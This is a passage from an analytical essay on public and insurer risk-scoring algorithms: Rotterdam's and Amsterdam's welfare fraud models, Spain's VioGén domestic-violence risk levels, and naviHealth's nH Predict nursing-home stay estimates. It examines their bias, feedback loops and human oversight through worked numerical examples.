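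To test whether gender itself affected the scores, the journalists ran two copies of the data through the model, one listing everyone as a man and the other listing everyone as a woman. The women were 1.25 times as likely as the men to score in the highest tenth. When the journalists varied language skill in the same way, people with poor Dutch were 2.2 times as likely as people with good Dutch to score that high. Parents were heavily over-represented among the high scores in the real data, but much less so when the journalists changed only parenthood, so most of the over-representation came from other things that parents have in common. An invented migrant mother was more than five times as likely as an invented single Dutch man to be flagged. However, people who spoke Turkish were under-represented among the high scores.

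A version of the story republished by the Rainforest Journalism Fund says that the model "discriminates based on ethnicity and gender". The test with two copies supports this in one sense, because the model treated otherwise identical men and women differently. But the city withheld the results of the investigations, so, as Braun and colleagues acknowledge, the journalists could not check whether investigators found wrongdoing less often among women with high scores than among men with the same scores.

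The evidence against the model's accuracy is stronger. The city's own evaluation found it only 50 percent more accurate than picking people at random. In a random sample, investigators found rule breaches in about 21 percent of cases. If "50 percent more accurate" refers to the share of checks that find a breach, the model would raise this to 31 or 32 percent, and more than two-thirds of the people it flagged would have done nothing wrong. An outside expert called this "essentially random guessing", which is a slight exaggeration.

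Some of the trouble came from the training data, which covered people the city had already investigated. About half of them had broken a rule, compared with 21 percent of the random sample. The city had found many of its cases through anonymous tips or through campaigns against a particular group, such as all the young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. Other groups were nearly absent. People under 27 make up about 7 percent of the city's welfare recipients, so a representative set would have contained about 880 of them, but the training data contained 52. Age was still the most important input, and being young raised a person's score.

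Rotterdam accepted the general finding of bias and said its own tests had led to a similar conclusion. It had changed the selection of inputs four times before suspending the model in 2021. Its programmers had written code to test whether the model flagged some groups too often, but the city confirmed that nobody had used the code.

### Two districts with the same error rate

Invented numbers are the easiest way to examine the suspicion that such models learn from their own results. Eastside and Westside have 1,000 claimants each, and 50 claims in each district, or 5 percent, contain an error. The welfare office checks 200 claims in Eastside and 40 in Westside, picked at random within each district. It finds 10 errors in Eastside and 2 in Westside.

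Eastside looks five times worse than the other district if the office counts errors, but both have an error rate of 5 percent when errors are divided by checks. Whether the office uses the count or the rate affects where next year's 240 checks go.

| How the office divides its checks | Checks in Eastside and Westside | Errors found |
|---|---|---|
| First year | 200 and 40 | 10 and 2 |
| In proportion to errors found | 200 and 40 | 10 and 2 |
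| All to the district with more errors found | 240 and 0 | 12 and 0 |
| In proportion to errors found per check | 120 and 120 | 6 and 6 |

Under the second rule, the gap stays the same. The office repeats the first year's split indefinitely, whatever caused it, and each year's results seem to confirm it. Under the third rule, Westside drops out of the records. The office finds 12 errors in total under every rule, so a manager who watches only the total will not notice anything wrong.

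Developers trained both Dutch models on correct cases as well as incorrect ones, so a group that officials checked often contributed more of both. In effect, the models estimated errors per check. This is an improvement on counting errors alone, but it corrects only for the number of checks.

### The bias that remains

The number of errors per check depends on whom the office picks within each district. Suppose it still checks 200 Eastside claimants at random, but in Westside it checks only 40 people named in tips, 10 of whom have errors. The office now finds errors in 25 percent of its Westside checks and 5 percent of its Eastside checks, though the districts are still identical. Braun and colleagues raise the same possibility about gender in Rotterdam. If tips uncover more fraud than other methods and more often concern women, a model will associate women with fraud.

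The recorded error rate depends partly on how thoroughly investigators check. Suppose 5% of cases in both Eastside and Westside contain errors. If investigators visit homes in Eastside and catch every error, but send letters in Westside and catch half, they will find 10 errors in 200 Eastside checks and 1 in 40 Westside checks. Eastside then appears to have twice Westside's error rate.

Small samples also make estimated error rates unreliable. With 40 random checks and a true rate of 5 percent, the office has about a one in eight chance of finding no errors, and a slightly higher chance of finding four or more, which would suggest a rate of at least 10 percent. Rotterdam's group of young people was not much larger, at 52, and the city had not picked them all at random.

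New checks can also correct a model's overestimates while leaving its underestimates in place. Suppose a model estimates the fraud rate at 10 percent in Eastside and 3 percent in Westside, when the true rate is 5 percent in both. The office sends its checks to Eastside, and after a few hundred of them the estimate falls to the correct 5 percent. That is still higher than the estimate for Westside, so the office keeps checking Eastside and never finds out that its Westside figure is too low. The checks record false positives, which can be used to correct the model, but they miss false negatives because nobody checks those people.

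The childcare benefits model seems to have gone through the first half of this process. According to the Ministerie van Financiën, the nationality indicator lost weight over the years because the model received more examples of correct claims from people without Dutch nationality. By October 2018 the indicator no longer helped predict errors in childcare claims, and the tax authority removed it. This differs from the usual description of a feedback loop, in which a bias can only grow.

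The correction is a weak defence, though, because it took five years and some of the evidence for it came from checks on parents who had done nothing wrong. The authority had also improved its website and application form in the meantime, so the indicator may have become outdated because applicants made fewer mistakes. The training data also included some randomly chosen claims, which would have helped with the correction.

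### Amsterdam's attempt to remove the bias

Rotterdam wrote a bias test but did not use it. The French social security agency told Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited its own model for bias. Amsterdam appears to have taken the problem more seriously. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes how the city tried to remove bias from its system, Smart Check, ran a pilot, compared the system with its caseworkers, and eventually decided to stop the project.

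Developers trying to make a score fairer can start by deleting sensitive inputs such as nationality. But a model can still recover much of a person's background from other entries, such as Rotterdam's language measures. Developers can also adjust the model until it treats groups alike in the old files, but any flaws in those files carry over into the correction.

Suppose a model wrongly flags 30 of every 100 blameless migrants in the old investigation records and 20 of every 100 other blameless people. Its developers lower the migrants' scores until both figures are 20. The original gap may have arisen only because investigators used to pick migrants with unusually complicated finances. If so, among ordinary applicants the unadjusted model would wrongly flag 20 of every 100 blameless people in both groups. The adjustment, which removes a third of the migrants' flags, would lower their figure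 to about 13 and leave everyone else's at 20.

Developers cannot learn this from the old files, so a pilot on new applications is worth its cost even if the results end the project. They also have to decide beforehand what they mean by equal treatment. If one group actually makes more errors, perhaps because the form is in a language its members read badly, a model that flags both groups at the same rate will usually be right more often about one group than the other.

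Comparing a model with caseworkers is also difficult. If 100 files picked by the model contain 30 errors and 100 picked by caseworkers contain 25, the model has found more. But these figures leave out the errors that both missed, and they don't show whether the model or the caseworkers would more often flag a migrant who had done nothing wrong. A decision to stop using the model doesn't settle whether caseworkers are fairer, and somebody still has to choose which applications to investigate.

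### Caseworkers, models and random checks

Defenders of these systems reply that caseworkers left to themselves also choose unfairly, and the Dutch evidence supports this. Officials decided without a model to investigate every Ghanaian applicant, and they picked out families with Caribbean roots by hand, calling them an "Antillean nest". A government letter to the Tweede Kamer acknowledges that the human rights institute found enough evidence to presume indirect discrimination by the benefits office. The institute found that the office's working methods in general affected people of foreign origin considerably more often.

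A model is also easier to test for gender bias than caseworkers are, because anyone with access to it can change a claimant's gender and run the file again, as the journalists did in Rotterdam. An office could give caseworkers made-up files that differ only in gender, but they might realise they were being tested, and the office would have to test each of them separately.

Still, the reply shows only that the old method was bad. A model fitted to the cases that caseworkers chose will repeat some of their unfairness and apply it to every claimant in the city. In May 2026, a commission urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling, citing the risk of discrimination, according to NL Times' *recipients of childcare benefits with dual nationality*. If agencies respond by going back to tips and hunches, the people they used to single out may be no better off.

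Random checks offer a way to judge both methods. The office gives every claimant a known chance of selection, written π, and counts each error it finds as 1/π errors:

estimated errors = Σ 1/πᵢ, summed over the errors found.

In the first year, Eastside claimants had a 20 percent chance of a check, so each of the 10 errors found there represents 5, for an estimated total of 50. Westside claimants had a 4 percent chance, so each of the 2 errors found there represents 25, also for an estimated total of 50. The office can check some groups more than others and still measure them fairly if it picks people at random within each group and everyone has some chance of being picked. It cannot do this with tips, because it does not know how likely each person was to be reported.

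Choosing some checks at random would modestly reduce the number of breaches found. On the figures for Rotterdam, the city would find about 315 breaches in 1,000 checks chosen by score, and about 294, or 7 percent fewer, if it chose 200 of the 1,000 at random. Those 200 checks would measure the overall breach rate to within about 6 percentage points. But they would include only about 14 people under 27, so the city would have to draw extra young people at random and give them less weight in the total.

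To compare caseworkers with a model, an office could draw 500 claims at random and have each side mark the 50 it would investigate. An investigator who had seen neither set of marks would then check all 500. The office would learn how many errors each side had caught and missed, and how often each had marked blameless people from different groups. It makes sense to hide the score and the reason from the investigator too, because both sides are measured against the investigator's findings. But a reviewer deciding whether to stop Leila's payment needs to know what the suspicion is.

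Investigators can still treat people unequally when a lottery picks the files. If an investigator reads migrants' bank statements line by line and skims everyone else's, he will find more errors among migrants. The office can limit this by requiring the same documents from everybody and having a second person repeat some of the checks. It also has to choose a check it is willing to impose on people it has no reason to suspect. Few offices would want to defend sending someone to count the toothbrushes in a home picked by lottery, although most of the people Rotterdam's model flagged had probably done nothing wrong either.

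## Police risk scores for domestic violence in Spain

Since 2007, police everywhere in Spain except Catalonia and the Basque Country have used a system called VioGén when a woman reports a violent partner, to estimate whether he will attack her again. Her police protection depends on the score, so the greater danger is a score that is too low, whereas the Dutch welfare models did most of their harm to people whose scores were too high. Officers see the score, know the questions behind it and can raise it but not lower it.

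### The form and the levels

After a woman reports violence, an officer completes a form, and software turns the answers into a risk level. The interior ministry's manual for officers, *Guía de procedimiento 2020* (Gabinete de Coordinación y Estudios, 2020), lists 35 indicators. They cover the history of violence, the man's behaviour and background, the woman's vulnerabilities, any children, and aggravating circumstances. The woman never fills in the form. The officer should compare her account with documents and what witnesses, relatives and the man say.

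The software adds up the weights of the indicators that are present. Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) gives the cut-offs for an earlier version of the form, on which scores could range from 0 to 77. Low risk began above 9.4, medium above 21.9, high above 34.7 and extreme above 45.3. The developers wanted few false negatives, even if that meant more false positives. But they also matched the levels to the protection that the police had the resources to provide, so whether a woman was rated medium risk depended partly on how many officers were available.

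Women at the lowest risk levels mainly get follow-up calls, according to a New York Times investigation republished by The Star as *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). At higher levels the police patrol near the woman's home and monitor the man's movements, and at the extreme level they watch over her around the clock. The Interior Ministry's current rules, *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), make the measures for each level compulsory and let officers add others. They also abolish the lowest of the five earlier levels, "no apreciado" (negligible risk).

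| Level | Share of active cases, 2021 | Routine reassessment under the 2025 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 45.30% | Level abolished |
| Low | 41.82% | Within 60 days if court measures are in force, otherwise 90 |
| Medium | 12.02% | Within 30 days |
| High | 0.83% | Within 7 days |
| Extreme | 0.02% | Within 72 hours |

About 14 of the 69,469 active cases in 2021 were at the extreme risk level. The routine schedule starts after a first follow-up assessment. Police must carry out this assessment within 15 days for women at medium risk or above, and for women at low risk if a court has imposed measures on the man. If the man attacks again or breaches an order, the officer uses the initial form again.

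### Officers can raise a level but not lower it

Officers may raise the risk level if evidence that the form doesn't cover suggests that the woman needs more protection, but they may not lower it. The level can still fall at a later reassessment if the answers on the form have changed.

The rule makes sense because failing to send a patrol may lead to a death, while sending an unnecessary one wastes only a few hours. It also protects women from officers who don't believe them. One woman told Eticas that an officer had called her a liar, and that she waited at the station until the shift changed so she could report to somebody else. But an officer like that can still keep the risk level down by answering "no" to questions he hasn't properly explored.

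Patrols are also limited. A commander in Seville told the Times that his teams receive about 20 new cases a day and could not give every victim police protection. In some places one officer is responsible for more than 100 women. When an officer raises a victim's risk level, police must take further measures, which require more of their time.

### Women killed after low scores

Stefany González Escarraman went to the police near Seville in 2016 after her husband punched and choked her. VioGén rated her risk as negligible. The next day a judge refused her a restraining order, citing that rating and her husband's lack of a criminal record. About a month later her husband stabbed her to death. Her family won a verdict against the state in 2020. The judge could have acted as a second reviewer but relied partly on the rating the police had already accepted.

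The Times investigation, as printed in The Star, found that 990 women in Spain had been killed by a current or former partner since 2007. VioGén had assessed 247 of them. Nobody had reported the other 743 cases to the police, so a better score could not have helped those women. The interior ministry declined to disclose the risk levels of the 247, so the reporters used reports from a judicial agency, released almost every year from 2010 to 2022, which gave the levels of 98 women. Of those 98 women, 55 (56 percent) had been rated at negligible or low risk.

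Women rated below medium risk made up 83 percent of active cases in 2024, so if the scores had no predictive value, about 81 of the 98 deaths should have been among them. The actual number was 55. The other 43 deaths were among women rated at medium risk or above, which implies that women at those levels were killed at nearly four times the rate of the rest. This is a rough estimate, because it compares killings over many years with the active cases of a single year, and the 98 may not be typical of the 247. Protection may also have saved some women at the higher levels, in which case the scores predict risk better than the deaths suggest.

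The ministry objected that some of the killings happened more than a year after the first assessment and that a different partner committed others. It added that homicide is too rare to predict accurately, and that about 0.03 percent of the 814,000 women who had reported violence were later killed. The ministry called it an "incontestable fact" that VioGén has helped to reduce violence. Government figures show that repeat attacks fell from 40 to 15 percent of cases.

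The objections about timing and partners are fair, but only the ministry can say how many deaths they affect, which it could do by publishing all 247 risk levels. The fall in repeat attacks is weaker evidence than the ministry suggests, because policing and the law also changed during those years and Spain has no comparison group. Creating one by leaving some women without protection would be hard to defend.

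### Fifty killings in 100,000 cases

The ministry is right about rare events, and an example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose the police follow 100,000 women for a year and partners kill 50 of them, which is more than the real figure of about 15 a year (247 deaths since 2007). Suppose also that a very good score puts 10 percent of the women in a high-risk level, and that group includes 70 percent of the women killed.

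| | Women | Killings in the year | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk level | 10,000 | 35 | 1 in 286 |
| Everyone else | 90,000 | 15 | 1 in 6,000 |

The 10,000 women in the high-risk level are 21 times as likely to die as the others, but 9,965 of them survive the year. Another 15 women die after the police tell them they are not at high risk. A prediction that no woman would be killed would be right in 99.95 percent of cases, but it would not help the police protect anyone.

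Catching more of the 15 killings that the high-risk level misses means flagging far more women. In 2019 the ministry added a second calculation, the H-scale, to identify women at risk of being killed among those the main form rates at medium risk or below, and to move them to a higher level. Eticas reports that the H-scale correctly clears 60 percent of the women who are not killed. The audit gives the share of killings the scale catches as 0.084, probably a misprint for 0.84, since 0.084 would be worse than chance. If a test that accurate screened all 100,000 women, it would flag about 40,000 of them and catch 42 of the 50 killings. That is seven more killings than the high-risk level catches, with four times as many women flagged.

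An officer could not learn from experience to do better. If she looks after 100 women, 90 of them outside the high-risk level, she will see one killing among those 90 about every 67 years. Overrides that look pointless in hindsight may still be good ones. Suppose officers raise the level of 4,500 of the 90,000 women. If they choose at random, they will reach on average fewer than one of the 15 who would die. If they choose based on a fact that multiplies the risk by ten, they will reach seven or eight, but 599 of every 600 women whose level they raise would have survived anyway. A 1 in 600 risk of being killed may well justify regular patrols, but hardly a full-time guard for each woman.

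VioGén mainly predicts repeat violence, which is much more common than homicide. According to the ministry's figures, about 8 percent of women rated at negligible risk and 14 percent of those rated at low risk have reported further harm. One in seven is a high rate for a category called "low". In *La valoración policial del riesgo de violencia contra la mujer pareja* (2018), the system's developers, González Álvarez, López Ossorio and Muñoz Rivas, argue that a prediction should state how likely and how severe the violence is, and over what period. An officer or a judge can learn very little of this from a one-word rating.

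The main validation work also measured repeat violence. Researchers tested an earlier form on 3,907 women who reported violence in the autumn of 2015, using 60 percent of the cases to build the formula and 40 percent to check it, and followed the women until the end of April 2016. At the ministry's homicide rate of 0.03 percent, about one woman in the whole sample would later be killed, so the study cannot show how well the form predicts homicide. It also relied on reports to the police, so a woman who was attacked again but was too frightened to report it would be counted as not having been attacked again. Eticas found that most published studies came from people who had helped to build VioGén. It offered the ministry a free confidential audit, which never took place.

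### What 95 percent acceptance means

Critics of VioGén often say that officers keep the automatic risk level in 95 percent of cases. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, a summary of its audit, lists this among its main results. But the full audit cites a 2014 study by Zurita Bayona for the number, as does AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* (2020). The Times attributes its 95 percent figure to officials. So the figure may well come from a single count that is more than a decade old and predates the current forms.

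None of these accounts gives the denominator, which could be women, first assessments or all assessments. By January 2025 the police had carried out more than 7.1 million assessments of about 831,500 women, an average of between eight and nine each. Most were therefore repeats, and an officer who reassesses a quiet case has little reason to change the result. The one-way rule inflates the figure further, because an officer who thinks a level is too high has to accept it.

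Even if accurate, recent data showed that officers accept 95 percent of the scores, that would not prove automation bias. Officers have just answered the 35 questions, so the score already reflects much of what they know. They are supposed to override it only for evidence that the form leaves out, which ought to be uncommon, like Meehl's broken leg. Bail judges departed from their scores far more often and mostly made the decisions worse.

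There are also reasons to suspect that officers sometimes accept the automatic level without properly checking it. Eticas cites a report that officers relied on it more when the pandemic increased their workload. If the cases had not changed, those officers were probably checking less. Officers also have an incentive to accept a low level, because raising it creates work and accepting it gives them some protection from blame if the woman is attacked. Susana Pavlou, who co-wrote a European Union report on VioGén, told the Times that the algorithm "kind of absolves the police of any responsibility".

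The police could tell agreement from deference by asking officers to write down their own risk level before they see the software's. Ujué Agudo, a researcher interviewed by the Times, recommends this order for decisions in general. For example, officers might do this for 1,000 women whom the software rates as low risk. If they first choose a higher level for 50 women and then raise those 50, the 95 percent acceptance rate reflects agreement. If they first choose a higher level for 200 but raise only 50 after seeing the software's rating, the acceptance rate is still 95 percent, but in 150 cases they gave up their own rating for the software's.

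Deferring to the score might have been sensible if it was more accurate than the officers. The police can check by following the 150 women in these cases and comparing them with the 800 whom both the officer and the software rated as low risk, since both groups received the same protection. If 14 percent of each group report further violence, officers lost nothing by deferring. If 28 percent of the 150 do, that group will include about 42 victims instead of 21, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The test has to use repeat violence because, at the invented rate of 1 in 6,000, a group of 150 would almost certainly include no killings. The police could also plant cases with known errors to test whether officers notice a wrong score.

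### Fear, separation and missing answers

The form already records whether the woman thinks the man could attack her very violently or even kill her (indicator 35) and whether she has told him in the past six months that she intends to leave (indicator 34). An officer who raises the risk level only because she answered "yes" to these questions is counting the same facts twice.

The woman can add detail to her yes-or-no answers. Six weeks before Eva Jaular's former boyfriend killed her and their baby daughter in 2021, he jabbed a knife into the sofa beside her and said, "look how well it sticks". VioGén had rated her as low risk. A "yes" to a question about threats or weapons leaves out most of what that remark conveys. An officer who hears the remark has a specific reason to raise the risk level. On the follow-up form, the woman also rates her own risk and the officer records whether he agrees.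 Analysts could use those two answers to test whose judgement better predicts further violence.

A separation can make a correct score outdated. Suppose a woman receives a low risk rating and tells her husband two weeks later that she is leaving. If no court measures are in force, her next routine reassessment could be almost 11 weeks away. The 2025 rules require a new assessment when the police receive relevant information, but somebody has to tell them. An officer could ask about separation in every follow-up call.

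An unanswered question can also keep the risk level too low. On the earlier form, only indicators marked as present added points, so "don't know" appears to have counted the same as "no". Suppose Pilar scores 20 on that form, just inside the low level, and nobody asks whether her husband has a psychiatric disorder. If he has one, marking it would add 3 points and move her to medium risk. The ministry now tells officers to leave as few "don't know" answers as possible and gives them up to 72 hours to complete the first assessment.

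Lobna Hemid's case shows why the extra time is useful. Her husband beat her with a piece of a broken shoe rack in January 2022, and the police questioned her that night, when she was tired and wanted to go home. They accepted a low rating. Neighbours said the police had not interviewed them, and the police had also not spoken to staff at her children's school, who had seen signs of trouble. Her husband ignored a restraining order and killed her seven weeks after the assessment, the day before she was due to file for divorce in court. Her form is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether better answers would have changed her risk level. Under the 2025 rules, the restraining order would have required a reassessment within 15 days of the first one.

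Eticas interviewed 31 women who had been through the system, and more than 80 percent reported problems with the questionnaire. One had an anxiety attack while answering it and went to hospital. Eticas found the women through a survivors' network, so the percentage may not apply to everyone, but other accounts also describe problems. A woman called Luz told the Times that VioGén repeatedly rated her as low risk because she was ashamed and afraid, and knew some of the officers. After she worked with a specialist lawyer, her level rose to extreme and she received round-the-clock protection.

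### What changed in 2025

The revised system, VioGén-2, has run since October 2024, and the new rules took effect in mid-2025, according to *The new protocol adapts the operating procedure* (Spain's Ministry of Territorial Policy, 2025). *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (The Star, 2025) reports that officials said they had long planned the changes and that entering more information would make the predictions more accurate.

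Now that the negligible level has been abolished, judges can no longer cite it to refuse a restraining order. But if the old negligible and low groups merge, about 85 percent of women will share one level, even though 14 percent of one group and 8 percent of the other had reported further harm. The new rules divide the low level by whether court measures are in force, which affects how soon the police reassess a woman but does not measure her risk. VioGén-2 does not use machine learning or adjust its cut-offs as results come in, so the ministry has to find and correct outdated scores itself.

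The police must now also tell each woman her level and the main indicators behind it. In the Eticas interviews, 35 percent of the women had not been told their level. (The summary page reverses this and gives 35 percent as the share who knew.) If a woman whose husband has threatened to kill her learns that her file contains no threats, she can ask the officer to correct it before she goes home.

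## Predicted nursing-home stays and the staff who review them

At the American company naviHealth, front-line staff can approve more days of care for older people recovering in nursing homes, but only a physician can refuse them. Spanish police officers work under a similar rule, which lets them raise a woman's risk level but not lower it. Former naviHealth staff say that, despite the company's rule, their managers expected patients to leave by the date an algorithm had predicted.

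NaviHealth works for insurers in Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to traditional Medicare. Medicare is public health insurance that mainly serves Americans over 65. The government pays the private insurers a set amount per member, so each extra day in a nursing home costs them money. In traditional Medicare, someone who has spent three days in hospital can typically have up to 100 days in a nursing home. Private plans must cover the same services, but they check more often whether a patient still needs them.

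### Frances Walter's 16.6 days

In 2019 Frances Walter, who was 85 and lived alone, entered a Wisconsin nursing home with a shattered shoulder and an allergy to pain medicine. Ross and Herman (2023) report in an investigation for the health news site STAT that naviHealth's algorithm, nH Predict, estimated she would be ready to leave after 16.6 days. On the 17th day her insurer, Security Health Plan, stopped paying. According to her medical notes, her pain was at the top of the scale, and she could not dress, use the toilet or push a walker without help.

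Walter spent her life savings on further care and had to enrol in Medicaid, the public scheme for people with little money. More than a year later, a federal judge called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and found that the insurer owed her for more than three weeks of treatment.

Two days before the denial, a naviHealth medical director cited the 16.6-day estimate among the reasons for asserting that Walter had recovered too far to qualify for coverage, although naviHealth told STAT that it does not use the tool to make coverage decisions. The denial's timing alone does not prove that the estimate decided the matter, since a physician could have reached the same view on the same day.

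### An average used as a deadline

nH Predict compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities with a database of six million earlier patients. A case manager answers questions such as how much trouble the patient has eating with a spoon, and the software returns an expected length of stay, a discharge date and the likely need for therapy and help at home. NaviHealth has published no study of how accurate these predictions are. It told KFF Health News, for *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care*, that they "are estimates only".

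Length of stay is a proxy for the time a patient needs. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician at Berkeley who studies bias in algorithms, told STAT that it also depends on family support, the patient's home and what she can afford. A patient who left on day 12 because her money ran out looks the same in the records as one who left because she had recovered.

Even an estimate without this flaw makes a poor deadline. Suppose ten patients with identical records need 8, 10, 12, 13, 15, 16, 18, 22, 26 and 30 days. An estimate of 17 days exactly matches their average. But if the insurer stops paying after day 17 and everyone still there leaves, four patients go home too soon and lose a total of 28 days of care.

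The average stay in the records is now 14.2 days. If analysts refit the formula to these records and the insurer again uses the result as a deadline, the next average will be about 12.8. The predicted stay keeps shrinking in this feedback loop even though patients recover no faster. Outsiders can't tell whether this has happened at naviHealth, because the company has not disclosed exactly where its data come from. It told STAT that the database covers other Medicare Advantage members, whose insurers also had a reason to keep stays short.

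### Two accounts of who decides

UnitedHealth, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, bought naviHealth in 2020. In 2023, the family of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man who had broken his leg and ankle, became lead plaintiffs in a lawsuit alleging that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of physicians. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*, an article in the newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, which is critical of insurers, reports that UnitedHealth covered about 19 days of his rehabilitation. His family then paid for nearly a year of care, until he died.

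UnitedHealth denies this. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), filed in court that February, describes two kinds of reviewer. About 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve further care but cannot deny it. They refer doubtful cases to one of about 122 medical directors, all physicians, who apply Medicare's criteria to the individual patient. UnitedHealth says the physicians do this without relying on nH Predict. The coordinators use the tool to prepare for a patient's return home and to help choose when to review a stay, although they ultimately set the schedule.

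Former staff, however, told Ross and Herman that in 2021 coordinators in at least two states complained that physicians were ending coverage for patients whom the coordinators had clearly marked as not ready to leave. Two of these patients still needed antibiotics through a drip, which Medicare counts as skilled care. A supervisor told staff that one of the physicians "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". NaviHealth said that it was not aware of these complaints and that it trains physicians to read every document in a case.

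The complaints are good evidence that some physicians overruled the people who knew the patients best. They are weaker evidence of automation bias, because a hurried or strict physician might have made the same decisions without any prediction.

UnitedHealth says that medical directors have "never" relied on the tool to refuse a request for care in advance, but it denies only in the present tense that they rely on it to end a stay. This leaves open whether they did so in the past. The wording may be accidental, but Walter and Lokken both lost coverage during a stay, and the lawsuit concerns coverage denials going back to 2019.

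### What a review date can do

The prediction can cause patients to lose coverage even if the physicians never see it, because it determines when reviews happen. Ruth, an invented patient, needs 30 days of care, but the tool predicts 17. Her coordinator schedules a review for day 17 and then every three days, and refers the case to a physician each time. In this example, a physician who reviews a patient in Ruth's condition wrongly ends payment 10 percent of the time.

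Ruth faces five reviews before day 30. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one goes wrong is

1 − 0.9⁵ = 41 percent.

If the reviews had begun on day 26, Ruth would have faced only two, and the chance would have been 19 percent. The physicians are equally careful in both cases. The prediction affects her much as the Dutch childcare model affected parents, by determining how often somebody looks for a reason to stop payments.

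UnitedHealth points out that Medicare requires periodic assessments, so some of these reviews would happen without the tool. But Ross and Herman report that naviHealth directed coordinators to time their reviews so patients could leave on the exact date projected. One former case manager said that when patients won an appeal, her supervisor told her to request new medical records at once so the company could start another review.

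Gary Bent, a retired physics professor recovering from brain surgery, won two appeals against naviHealth in the summer of 2022. A third denial followed within days, and he lost that appeal. He arrived home with a fever, and by the next morning he did not recognise his wife. He spent three weeks in hospital with bacterial meningitis. NaviHealth declined to discuss his case, but said that repeated denials can have good reasons, such as when a patient has been waiting only for someone to install a ramp at home.

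### Targets of 3 percent and 1 percent

Internal documents obtained by Ross and Herman show that naviHealth measured how closely stays matched the predictions. In 2022 it told case managers, who did the coordinators' work, to keep their patients' total days within 3 percent of the projection. In 2023 it cut the margin to less than 1 percent, so if the algorithm projected a total of 100 days for ten patients, their combined stays had to come to fewer than 101.

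NaviHealth confirmed the 1 percent target but said it was based on company-wide data, was one of several measures, and did not apply to individual patients. The last point has some merit, because patients who recover early offset those who need longer stays. If the estimates are right on average, a large enough group should come close to the target without anyone leaving too soon.

A single case manager's group is too small for differences between patients to average out. One case manager interviewed had 27 patients. If they resembled the ten in the earlier example, the tool would allot them a total of 459 days, and 1 percent of that is less than 5 days. One patient who needs 30 days instead of 17 goes over by 13 days, almost three times that allowance. A case manager who let every patient stay exactly as long as necessary would, by chance alone, miss the 3 percent target about a third of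 the time and the 1 percent target nearly half the time. Managers tracked these results every month.

Former case managers said they risked discipline or dismissal if they missed the target. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said naviHealth fired her in 2023 partly for missing it, though she had also missed paperwork deadlines. UnitedHealth said it does not give employees incentives to use a tool to deny care. Still, a case manager who is already over her limit knows that requesting another extension will make her figures worse.

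The 2023 target also counted "short stays", including those of patients who soon went back to hospital. A patient who deteriorates and returns to hospital on day 3 would therefore help the case manager meet her target. A target for avoiding such returns would reward almost the opposite behaviour.

A target like this also removes the evidence of whether the predictions are any good. If patients leave when the algorithm predicts because staff have made sure of it, the predictions will look almost perfect, even for patients who went home unable to dress themselves. Outsiders can only guess whether Spain's police officers are deferring to the score when they agree with it, whereas naviHealth had made agreement with the algorithm part of its staff's performance goals.

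Some former staff found the tool useful for understanding what a patient might need but objected to treating its predicted date as a target. One supported using the tool because most people want to go home and are less likely to catch an infection there.

### What the Senate and the court have established

*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, draws on more than 280,000 pages of documents from three insurers. UnitedHealthcare, UnitedHealth's insurance arm, increased its refusal rate for advance requests for care after a hospital stay from 10.9 percent in 2020 to 16.3 percent in 2021 and 22.7 percent in 2022. During those years it was automating parts of the process. In early tests of one tool, reviews became faster and denials increased. In its minutes, the company attributed the increase in denials to evidence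 that the original reviewers had missed.

Part of the rise might be a return to normal after the pandemic, during which at least one other large insurer temporarily relaxed its requirements. But that cannot easily explain the increase in refusals of nursing-home care, because UnitedHealthcare's rate in 2022 was nine times its 2019 rate. NaviHealth had taken over this work in July 2019. Stricter staff or stricter software would produce such an increase, and the Senate figures do not distinguish between the two. The figures are also for admission requests, whereas Lokken's family is complaining about the end of a stay.

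The lawsuit could produce better evidence. A judge dismissed most of the claims in 2025 because federal Medicare law overrides them, leaving only the claims that UnitedHealth broke its contracts. The company said in its policy documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, so the case now depends on whether they did.

On 9 March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over records of how it developed nH Predict, whether it meant the tool to replace physicians, and what savings it expected from buying naviHealth (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order*, 2026). UnitedHealth must also produce records on the evaluation, pay and discipline of the coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about this care. The judge refused the plaintiffs' request for the tool's data, rules and source code. Without them it will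 be hard to test how accurate the predictions are, but the contract claims concern who made the decisions, not the tool's accuracy.

The judge expressly left open whether UnitedHealth uses nH Predict to decide coverage. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, the case moved towards a decision on class certification over the summer of 2026, and the latest docket entries are mostly scheduling orders and a new answer from the company. The court has not yet granted certification, which would let the plaintiffs sue on behalf of other members.

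Both sides accept that the tool estimates the length of stays and helps set review dates, and naviHealth has acknowledged its target. The allegation that physicians relied on the estimate instead of their own judgement remains unproven.

### The "90 percent error rate"

The complaint in the Lokken case alleges that only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed their denials and that those who did won about 90 percent of the time. News stories and social media posts often report the 90 percent figure as nH Predict's error rate, but it covers only denials that were appealed. If both numbers are right, 10,000 denials lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals, and nobody knows how many of the other 9,980 denials were wrong.

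Even if every reversal corrected a real error, the share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 0.18 percent to 99.98 percent. This is another case of selective outcomes, like the missing outcomes of defendants whom judges detained. People who appeal are unlikely to be typical, because families are more likely to fight a plainly absurd denial. But for the true error rate to be as low as 13 percent, wrongly denied patients would have to be about 60 times as likely to appeal as other denied patients. The alleged figures, if accurate, would therefore still be worrying.

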